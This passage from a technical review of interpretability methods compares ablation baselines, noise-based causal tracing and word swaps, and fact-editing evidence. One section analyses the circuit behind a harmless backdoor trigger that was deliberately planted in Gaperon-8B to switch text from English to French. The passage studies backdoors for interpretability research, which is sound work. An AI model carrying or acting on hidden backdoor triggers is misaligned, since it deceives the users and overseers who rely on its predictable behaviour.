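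Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced only 15.2% of these mistakes and gave the right answer on the rest. Under resampling, where its faithfulness was much lower, it reproduced 40.6%.

With only two names to choose from, a less accurate circuit will reproduce more of the model's mistakes by luck, which could explain why resampling seems to do better here. To test for a related problem, Zhang and colleagues paired mistakes by the model with sentences that it got right by an equally narrow margin. Under resampling, the circuit chose the wrong name on 40.0% of the paired mistakes and 28.7% of the sentences the model got right. Under mean ablation, the figures were 14.8% and 5.1%. The gap is about 11 points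 under resampling and 10 under mean ablation, so resampling mainly made the circuit less accurate and hardly made it more like the model.

The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but left out much of what causes the model's mistakes. After Zhang and colleagues restored 63 more combinations of head and position, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes on new sentences, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 points.

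### A compiled model with two correct circuits

In a trained model nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell which test is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

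The model has two layers with one attention head each, and it doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. One of its remaining connections runs directly from the input to the second-layer head. The head uses this connection only to get each token's position, and the positions are the same for every input of a given length.

This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which deletes the positional information and makes the model fail, but not under resample ablation. The resampled replacement comes from another input but contains the same positional information, so nothing that the head uses changes. The connection is a real counterpart to the invented component, which has a mean but no variance.

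This had already caused confusion. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, tested three search methods on this model and another compiled model, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. The methods all used or approximated resampling, and they appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and adapted all three methods to work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

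### Whether a clear question settles the matter

Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts and the ablation together define a task. Zero ablation gives the right circuit if computing the proportion includes finding each token's position, and resampling does if the positions are taken as given. They apply the same reasoning to IOI, where zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who wants to know only how the model picks which name to produce.

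A reader objected that a clear enough question determines the one right ablation, and that zero ablation, for example, is right for learning what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed and said they had meant this. They also accepted a correction to the IOI example. A mean taken over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name about as well as zero does, so mean ablation answers their second question only if the mean is taken over sentences in which a name is expected.

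This settles some of the six choices but not all of them. Someone who claims a set of edges should ablate edges, and someone who wants to include fixed information should choose a baseline that deletes it. The choice between mean and resample ablation is harder because, if both draw on the same three-name sentences, both remove the names and keep the grammar. They differ only in what they insert: mean ablation inserts a blend of many names, and resample ablation inserts specific wrong names. That difference changed the IOI circuit's score from 0.956 to 0.644. Miller and colleagues say there is often no clearly correct method for such choices.

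### When a search chooses what to ablate

People found the IOI circuit by hand. When an algorithm searches for a high-scoring circuit instead, it can exploit any weakness in the test.

The debate over weight-sparse models shows the problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at a target value. They fixed all other nodes at their means over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar overall performance. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

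Gao and colleagues considered the objection that mean ablation pushes a model out of distribution. They replied that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This argument is reasonable for an ablation fixed in advance, but much weaker when an optimiser compares many possible ablations and keeps the best, because the optimiser will find the rare ones that help by accident.

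*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication with small models trained on simple stories, gives evidence that the search can find circuits for behavior the model does not have. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", and about 10 nodes were enough. In a nonsense version of the task, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but if the method only uncovered what the model already does, it should not have found such a circuit at all.

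Another test searched for circuits using only sentences that named two people of opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". On these, a circuit can choose the correct pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 found circuits that reached the required loss. Many of these circuits used the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, even though they scored well on the original sentences.

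Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating most nodes makes the stream smaller, so normalisation magnifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Fixing the scaling at the full model's values led to much larger circuits at the same loss. These circuits generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the change did not solve the problem.

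These experiments used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but, according to the replication, might have been less faithful. The results therefore cast doubt on the search method, but they don't show that any particular circuit in the original study is wrong. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on faithfulness scores. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, which implies that the model should fail on long lists, and the full, unablated model did. They also found that ablating a circuit's few nodes ruins performance, which shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the ablated one. In the replication, one node responded to female names in the ablated model and to male names in the full one.

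Ablating most of a network disrupts it much more than removing one head or another small set of parts, even without interactions among the parts removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that keeping only a subset of the model puts it far out of distribution, and that how far depends on the subset, not on whether it is the true circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that searches based on zero or mean ablation can return circuits that reflect compensation for the damage, and it uses activity from matched altered prompts instead. But circuits found that way may not hold up under other baselines either. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which also used altered prompts, circuits for the Python documentation task fell to an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation in two models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The circuits that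 held up under a different baseline generally kept most of the network.

Better averaging cannot fix every problem with a circuit's score. Suppose that three parts of a model add s, s and −s to its output, for a total of s. A circuit containing only the first part matches the model exactly on every prompt, so it scores 100% under either formula, with no spread. Yet it leaves out two parts that the model uses, and removing only the third from the full model would double the output. A circuit containing only the second part would score just as well as the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term *circuit non-uniqueness* for cases like this, in which two different circuits both come within a set tolerance of the full model's performance.

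One proposal, made in a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, is to use an adversarial search to choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so as to raise the loss as much as possible, instead of ablating them all together. In the example, the search could ablate the second part and leave the third, which would change the output from s to 0 and expose the omission. If the search could choose different nodes for each input, it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit perform badly, so under the proposal it must use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs.

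## Random noise and word swaps in the search for stored facts

The result of a denoising experiment depends on what the corruption removed from the prompt. The best-known denoising method is *causal tracing*, which researchers use to look for the place where a language model retrieves a fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

### The original experiment

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they repeated each run with ten random draws. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0%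 to 8.47%. They then restored activations from the clean run at one token and layer while leaving the noise on the subject.

Restoring the residual stream helped at two sites: the prompt's last token in the late layers and the subject's last token in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from it. At the second, the effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoration recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed.

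To find out which kind of layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer of either kind had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. They also restored the residual stream while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the restored information had to pass through the MLPs above.

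"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. This conclusion locates recall by the kind of layer, its depth and the token.

### Robustness tests with other kinds of noise

In the appendix, Meng and colleagues tested whether their results held under four other forms of corruption. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage to measure any recovery. Uniform noise between plus and minus three standard deviations gave smaller but still traceable effects. This noise is also weaker than the original, since its standard deviation is about 1.7 times that of the embeddings. Noise matched to the average and correlations of real embeddings also worked.

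In the fourth test, they also added noise to the token after the subject. Otherwise, the subject's last token was also the last noised token, so restoring it might have helped only by stopping the noise from spreading. The peak stayed at the subject's last token.

These tests show that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular distribution of noise. But they all add random numbers to embeddings rather than replacing the Space Needle with another landmark, so they could not reveal a distortion common to every kind of noise.

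### The same experiment with word swaps

Zhang and Nanda ran the missing test with 145 pairs of prompts that they built from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, so each could serve as the corrupted version of the other. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time.

The effects had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but that peak no longer stood out under word swaps, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swaps. GPT-2 large, a smaller model, also had a more pronounced peak under noise.

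Zhang and Nanda explicitly declined to call the noise results "illusory or overly inflated", although they later raised the possibility that noise could produce illusory results. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which proposes a noise-free method for models that process images and text, overstates their conclusion by citing them as having shown that noise can produce such results.

The two corruptions remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous building in a European capital, while noise destroys it. If the middle MLPs help to establish what kind of thing the subject is, restoring them repairs more damage under noise than under a swap. The higher peak with noise could then be genuine but reflect something broader than the recall of one fact.

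Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda also tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by restoring single MLP layers at the prompt's last token. Swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Noise can also obscure the effects of attention layers. When Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of noising them, the peak for attention at the prompt's last token rose from 20.2% to 42.6%. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used both noise and neutral words, and noise gave the lower recovery in early layers.

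*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compares noise with matched image pairs in models that judge whether an image and text are safe. Noise gave a weaker contrast, but in the runs where it did change the verdict, the results agreed with those from the image pairs. No fixed correction would therefore convert a noise result into a swap result.

### Evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism

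Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes part of the gap by putting the model out of distribution. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had described what many of the attention heads do. They corrupted only the second "John" in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The word swap changed this name to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

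The choice of corruption changed the sign as well as the size of the effect measured for head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10). On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice, which helps the model. But when Zhang and Nanda restored the head's clean output in the noised run, the model did worse, so the head appeared harmful. They saw no such effect under swaps. Because the head is in the first layer, it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

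They also examined the *name-mover heads*, which copy the name they attend to into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Under swaps, the heads kept the same pattern with the names reversed. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

On its own, that division of attention is weak evidence that the mechanism is broken. If the model has lost the information about which name is repeated, nothing favors either name, so even a properly working head might divide its attention this way.

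A restoration test gives better evidence. It restores the clean values of the *S-inhibition heads*, which reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. Under swaps, this brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, or full recovery. Under noise, the difference reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention remained abnormal. Zhang and Nanda speculate that corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes. The shortfall seems to be specific to noise, because recovery was complete under swaps even though the other routes also carried information from an altered prompt. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model than the factual-recall result.

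Even with this disruption, the two corruptions often identified the same heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Their lists for GPT-2 small overlap as follows:

| Task and metric | Heads found with swaps | Heads found with noise | Heads found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, logit difference | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| IOI, probability | 6 | 7 | 4 |
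| Greater-Than, logit difference | 5 | 8 | 3 |

On the IOI task, with logit difference as the metric, the attention heads identified using random noise included all those identified using word swaps, with effects of the same sign, and only one other. On the Greater-Than task, the two methods gave much less similar lists of heads, and the lists from word swaps agreed better with earlier work on the task.

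Which word Zhang and Nanda corrupted sometimes mattered more than whether they used noise or swaps. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main name-mover heads. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and measured effects by logit difference, both methods revealed all three, along with the two heads that work against the right answer.

### How windows enlarge a peak

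The choice to restore several layers together also affects the apparent peak. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to measure a group of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. They either restored all the layers in one run or restored each layer in its own run and added up the effects. Using noise and probability, as in the original experiment, they found that restoring the layers together gave a higher peak:

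| Window size | Peak when restored together, relative to the sum of separate effects |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 times |
| 5 layers | 1.75 times |
| 10 layers | 1.59 times |

Restoring single layers, without adding up the effects, produced a weak peak or none in the middle layers for every corruption and metric tested.

They suggest two explanations. Restoring adjacent layers together may keep corrupted information from passing through the gaps between them, or the layers may jointly perform a computation that no single layer can. In the second case the effect is real, but it belongs to the whole group of layers rather than the one at the centre of the window.

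Measuring effects in probability can produce some of this excess. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8%, and restoring each of two layers adds 1 to its logit. Restoring either layer raises the probability to 19%, a gain of 11 points. Restoring both raises it to 39%, a gain of 31 points, which is 1.4 times the sum of the separate gains. The layers seem to reinforce each other even though they contribute independently to the logit. This can't explain all of the excess, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across metrics, including the logit difference.

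Windows also make the location less precise. If one layer were responsible for the whole effect, every ten-layer window that included it would have the full effect, and the graph would show a plateau ten layers wide. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects seem small.

### Probability favours the last token

The metric changes which token appears most important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

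| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio above 1 favours the last token. Under noise, changing the metric from probability to logit difference puts the middle tokens ahead instead. The probability metric probably exaggerates the last token's lead for the same reason it exaggerates the effect of windows: when the starting probability is low, one large addition to a logit raises the probability more than several small additions made separately.

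Swaps flatten the peak across layers but strengthen the contrast between tokens, so they don't simply weaken the original finding. In the table, the last token does better under swaps than under noise with either metric.

Dividing by a small number can also create a peak. An earlier study of arithmetic divided the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda found an extremely pronounced peak with this metric under word swaps, largely because the probability in the corrupted run was tiny. Under noise, that probability was usually large enough to make the effect much smaller.

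### What remains of the claim about location

The role of the subject's last token has the best support. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) avoids Gaussian noise and still finds an early site at that token. The site appears both in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and in the transformer Pythia-2.8b, where MLP outputs have effects there. But this is an average tendency. When Meng and colleagues traced where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" was decisive and "Electric" hardly mattered.

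Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site in newer models. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which predict the next token, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens in stages. In all four, the main early site was in early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

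Park and Jo also located the site in the diffusion models without corrupting the prompt, so noise alone did not create it. They zeroed the MLP layers at the subject's last token in windows of ten and ranked the windows by the damage. The rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. A gradient-based method gave 0.90 and 0.98. These comparisons support the location, but because they all use ten-layer windows, they can't show that the site is narrower than that.

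The depth of the site is less certain. In GPT-2 XL, the best MLP window was centred on layer 17 of 48. *Moir* (2026), which proposes an editing method, places the peak in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4 of 32, much closer to the input. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original experiment in Gemma-2-2B and selects layers 3 to 10 for editing, where the effects of blocking MLPs and blocking attention differed most.

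Even within one model, the wording of a prompt can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". Individual examples like these don't show how common such shifts are, but they are a reason not to trace a fact to a single layer from one sentence.

The relative importance of MLPs and attention varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with noise. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the original pattern, with strong effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLPs.

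Different interventions gave conflicting results for those attention layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream while keeping one layer's output corrupted. This reduced recovery by only 8.25% for the attention layer with the most concentrated effect, compared with 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. But when they zeroed the outputs of five adjacent layers, early attention again appeared important. They prefer the zeroing result because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. That is plausible, but zero is an arbitrary baseline, so the result doesn't settle how much early attention contributes.

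In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used a single draw of noise for each prompt and found the strongest recovery in Qwen3-30B-A3B at layer 44 of 48. This late peak doesn't contradict the original claim, because they restored activity only at the prompt's last token, where Meng and colleagues also found a late site.

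Most re-tests on newer models use the same noise, and many also use the same windows. Choe and colleagues and Park and Jo both used noise of three standard deviations and measured probability. Their results show how far the original finding extends to other models, but not whether the peak across layers in those models would still appear if word swaps replaced the noise.

### A successful edit does not confirm the location

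Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the model gives, for example, "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

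Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where editing usually worked well.

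The correlation at layer 6 is less informative than it looks, because ROME scored 99% there on average and left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in editing success. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Localising facts by zeroing activity instead of adding noise did not restore the link between localisation and editing success.

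Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, not where changing the weights would best alter the answer. Layers add to the residual stream in turn, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. A successful edit at a layer is therefore little evidence that the model normally stores the fact there.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reviews follow-up studies in which the choice of layer again predicted editing success better than tracing did. Park and Jo compared average results across layers instead of results for individual facts. Tracing results and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA, but in Dream they diverged after the early-to-middle layers. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing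 them.

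## A language-switching trigger tested with two corruptions

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues studied a different behaviour and also first used noise as the corruption. They then repeated nine of their measurements with common English words instead, and concluded that all their structural claims held under both corruptions.

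### The trigger and its proposed circuit

Gaperon-8B is an English and French language model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor in the training text by adding a sequence of three Latin words (nine tokens) after which the text switches from English to French. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the trigger works 98.9% of the time.

Kulumba and colleagues measure the switch with a version of the logit difference. They subtract the average logit of a set of English words from the average logit of a set of French words at the prompt's last token. The median difference is +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 on the same kind of prompt without it.

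Kulumba and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that simple French-or-English classifiers, applied to the model's internal states, misclassify as English. Finally, the MLP in layer 31 converts the signal into higher logits for French words. They say the whole signal passes through the last token's position, which they call a serial bottleneck.

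### Nine measurements on the same prompts

Meng and colleagues added noise to token embeddings, but Kulumba and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with noise, so nothing of the original words remained. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model then produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags instead of English.

For the second corruption, they replaced each trigger token with a word chosen at random from 50 common English words, such as "the", "of" and "and". This *neutral-word corruption* uses real words, but nine of them in random order are not ordinary English either.

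The comparison used 30 prompts, with five random draws of each corruption per prompt. The recovery tests restored clean activity in a corrupted run. The suppression tests (the paper's term is "mitigation") put corrupted activity into a clean run.

| Measurement | Layers | Noise | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, residual stream at the last token | 3 and 5 | Lower (1% at layer 3) | Higher (47% at layer 3) |
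| Recovery, residual stream at the last token | 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of neutral words | Within about 3 points of noise |
| Recovery, MLP output at the last token | 31 | Within about 3 points of neutral words | Within about 3 points of noise |
| Suppression, residual stream at the last token | 5, 15 and 31 | Above 100% | About 95% |

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the early gap to noise disrupting the inputs of the heads in layers 4 to 7. These heads then cannot compose the trigger, even when the last token's clean state is restored. But neutral words also remove the trigger from the earlier positions, so the heads can't get it from there under either corruption. The 47% must therefore depend on information that had already reached the last token by layer 3. Noise seems to have masked this partial signal.

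The early result also contradicts their remark that noise was "inflating early-layer recovery estimates", because recovery at layer 3 was far lower under noise. They had originally worried that noise would widen the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, but it narrowed the gap. The median corrupted score was −0.9 under noise and −2.4 under neutral words, so the gaps were about 6.4 and 7.9 logits.

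Because of this, the same percentage can represent effects of different sizes. In the main experiment, which used noise and 100 prompts, restoring the last MLP's output recovered 62% of the gap, or about 4.0 logits. With neutral words, a recovery within 3 points of 62% would be 4.7 to 5.1 logits. This rough calculation from medians suggests that the MLP's share of the effect was similar under both corruptions, but that the effect in logits was larger with neutral words.

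### How suppression can exceed 100%

To test whether the last token's state is necessary, Kulumba and colleagues replaced it at one layer of an otherwise clean run. They then computed recovery in the usual way and subtracted it from 100%, which amounts to

suppression = (clean − ablated) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "ablated" is the logit difference after they replace that single state, and "corrupted" is the logit difference when they corrupt all nine trigger tokens at the input. A suppression of 100% means that replacing one state lowered the score exactly as far as corrupting the whole trigger did. The score can also fall further, as in this invented example:

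| Run | French logit | English logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Ablated | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 |

The clean and corrupted scores differ by 6. The ablation lowers the score by 6.6, so suppression is 6.6/6, or 110%. Recovery is (−1.6 + 1)/6, or −10%, and subtracting this from 100% also gives 110%.

An ablated run can fall below the corrupted run because it mixes two runs. The last token has a noised state, while later layers still read the intact trigger at the other positions. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the excess to degenerate activations that actively suppress both French and English, but suppressing both doesn't fully explain it. If the ablation had lowered both logits by 1 from their corrupted values, to 1 and 2, the difference would still be −1 and suppression exactly 100%. To pass 100%, the French logits must fall by more than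 the English ones, or the English ones must rise. Checking the two averages separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise for any logit difference, would show which happened.

The percentage also depends on the corrupted run's score. If a different corruption gave a score of −2.5 in the invented example, the same ablated run would count as 6.6/7.5, or 88%.

Something similar probably happened in the real experiment. When Kulumba and colleagues noised all nine trigger positions from layer 28, late in the network, they measured a suppression of about 108%, which is a drop of 6.9 logits on a gap of 6.4. A suppression of 95% under neutral words, on a gap of 7.9, is a drop of 7.5 logits. The layers differ and the medians are approximate, but the 108% suppression appears to be the smaller drop in logits.

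Replacing the trigger with nine neutral English words seems to make the model favour English more than it otherwise would. A suppression of about 95% on the neutral-word scale leaves the logit difference near −2.0, well below the −0.7 of a prompt with no trigger, although Kulumba and colleagues regard this as removing the trigger without any added push against French. Returning the model to the untriggered level would count as 78% on the same scale.

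### The scrambled trigger

A component might respond to the trigger's Latin tokens without responding to the trigger itself. To check for this, Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens at random, which breaks up the three words. Rearranging whole words would not have been enough, because five of the six possible word orders switch the language at least 96% of the time. The sixth, complete reversal, switches it 69.8% of the time.

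Shuffling the tokens nearly eliminates the switch. The median logit difference falls to −0.5, and French has the higher logit on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. These figures don't depend on a baseline because they come from runs in which no internal activity was replaced.

For the patching experiments on scrambled prompts, Kulumba and colleagues plotted logit differences rather than percentages. A scrambled prompt hardly favours French even before corruption, so its clean and corrupted scores are only about 0.25 logits apart (−0.76 and −1.01). A chance fluctuation of 0.1 logits would therefore count as 40% recovery, compared with less than 2% for triggered prompts. In logits, the scrambled results stayed flat across layers, while the triggered curve rose from about −1.0 at layer 0 to +5.5 at layer 31.

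Another way to handle small denominators is to limit extreme values. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, does this at the 5th and 95th percentiles. This doesn't help if the denominator changes sign. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a classifier of particle-physics data, Gaussian noise reversed the denominator's sign at every noise level tested, so recovery under noise was not comparable with recovery under the other corruptions.

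### Which structural claims were compared

Kulumba and colleagues list four findings as unaffected by the choice of corruption: an S-shaped recovery curve that is steepest around layers 4 and 5, the dominance of the last MLP, the serial bottleneck, and the dependence on token order. They give no threshold for what counts as agreement, and the nine measurements test some of these findings much more thoroughly than others.

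The evidence is strongest for the bottleneck, because replacing the last token's state removed nearly all of the preference for French under both corruptions. The results at layers 5 and 15 are the most informative, since later heads could have read the intact trigger again from earlier positions but evidently did not restore the effect.

Agreement at layer 31 is a much weaker test than agreement at layers 7 and 15 because an effect at layer 31 is expected whatever the corruption, as with the late site in causal tracing. The agreement at layers 7 and 15 indicates that the last token's state contains most of the necessary information by layer 7, although a restored state also includes everything that earlier layers computed in the clean run.

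The claim about the recovery curve has the least support. With neutral words, recovery is already 47% at layer 3, so the curve has risen almost halfway before the layers where it is supposed to be steepest. The comparison did not include layer 4. The results support a location in the early layers, but not the more precise location claimed.

A third kind of replacement also suggests an earlier location. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, studied the same model. It compared the real trigger with fake Latin triggers that had the same number of tokens in each word. The trigger's representation settled within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the network's depth, roughly layers 2 to 4.

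The early gap also casts doubt on Kulumba and colleagues' conclusion that many heads compose the trigger together. They based this on finding that no single head in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. However, they measured this only under noise, which lowered recovery most in this part of the network, so individual heads may matter more than these figures suggest.

Kulumba and colleagues re-measured no MLP other than the last, so the comparison tested the size of its effect but not its rank. Under noise, restoring the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had effects between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues regard these negative values as an artefact of putting clean output into a noised context, and using neutral words instead of noise might change their size or sign. The ranking is probably right, because another MLP would have to reach about 60% to overtake the last one.

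Their broader claim that no component between layers 8 and 30 contributes positively is less well supported. In their own noise results, attention in layer 17 has a positive effect of 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. With fake triggers, Lasnier and colleagues found that the most influential heads were mostly in the upper third of the network, including head 17 in layer 27. The studies used different metrics, and Lasnier and colleagues inserted each head's average activity instead of its value on the same prompt, so the results don't directly conflict. Ablating the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French text had almost no effect on the 8B model's French predictions, so those heads may carry the signal without being necessary for the predictions.

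Nobody repeated the scrambled patching experiments with neutral words, so the evidence about individual components comes only from noise corruption. The evidence that the model's output depends on token order doesn't require any corruption.

### Errors that both corruptions would share

The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* cautions that two methods can agree because they share a bias. Noise and neutral words differ in how unfamiliar they are to the model, so agreement between them is some evidence that the effect is not an artefact of unfamiliar embeddings. But both remove all nine Latin tokens, so neither can distinguish a response to the complete trigger from a response to its parts, which is why the scrambled control matters.

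Both sets of ablations also replace the last token's entire state, including any information about the rest of the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that either method of corrupting this position can produce nonsense. An ablation that damaged the model so badly that it scored French and English words equally would still give about 86% suppression on the noise scale and 70% on the neutral-word scale. The measured values are higher, but much of each could reflect general damage. Taking the replacement state from a scrambled or fake trigger would be a better test because it would preserve more of what the last token normally carries.

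### Which figures to quote

The logit differences and success rates for unaltered runs can be reported without mentioning a baseline. The last MLP's 62% recovery needs to be labelled as a noise result, with a note that neutral words gave a result within about 3 points on 30 prompts. The 95% suppression is usable if readers are also told that the neutral-word run favours English more strongly than an untriggered prompt does.

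Suppression above 100% shows only that replacing the last token's state removes the preference for French, not that noise removes more of it than neutral words do. The recovery figures for layer 3, 1% under noise and 47% under neutral words, should be reported together because either one alone would mislead. Until someone measures the small effects of individual early heads and the negative effects of the middle MLPs under a second corruption, even their order and signs are provisional.

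## Patching a single direction can wake an unused pathway

Kulumba and colleagues replaced the last token's entire state, whereas *subspace patching* replaces only the part of a state that lies along one or a few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally idle. This can happen even though the method looks more precise, given that many researchers think networks represent features as directions.

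### A two-dimensional example

Let v be a direction of length 1, a the state in the source run, and b the state in the run that the researcher alters. Subspace patching replaces b with

b + (v·a − v·b) v

where v·a measures how far a extends along v.

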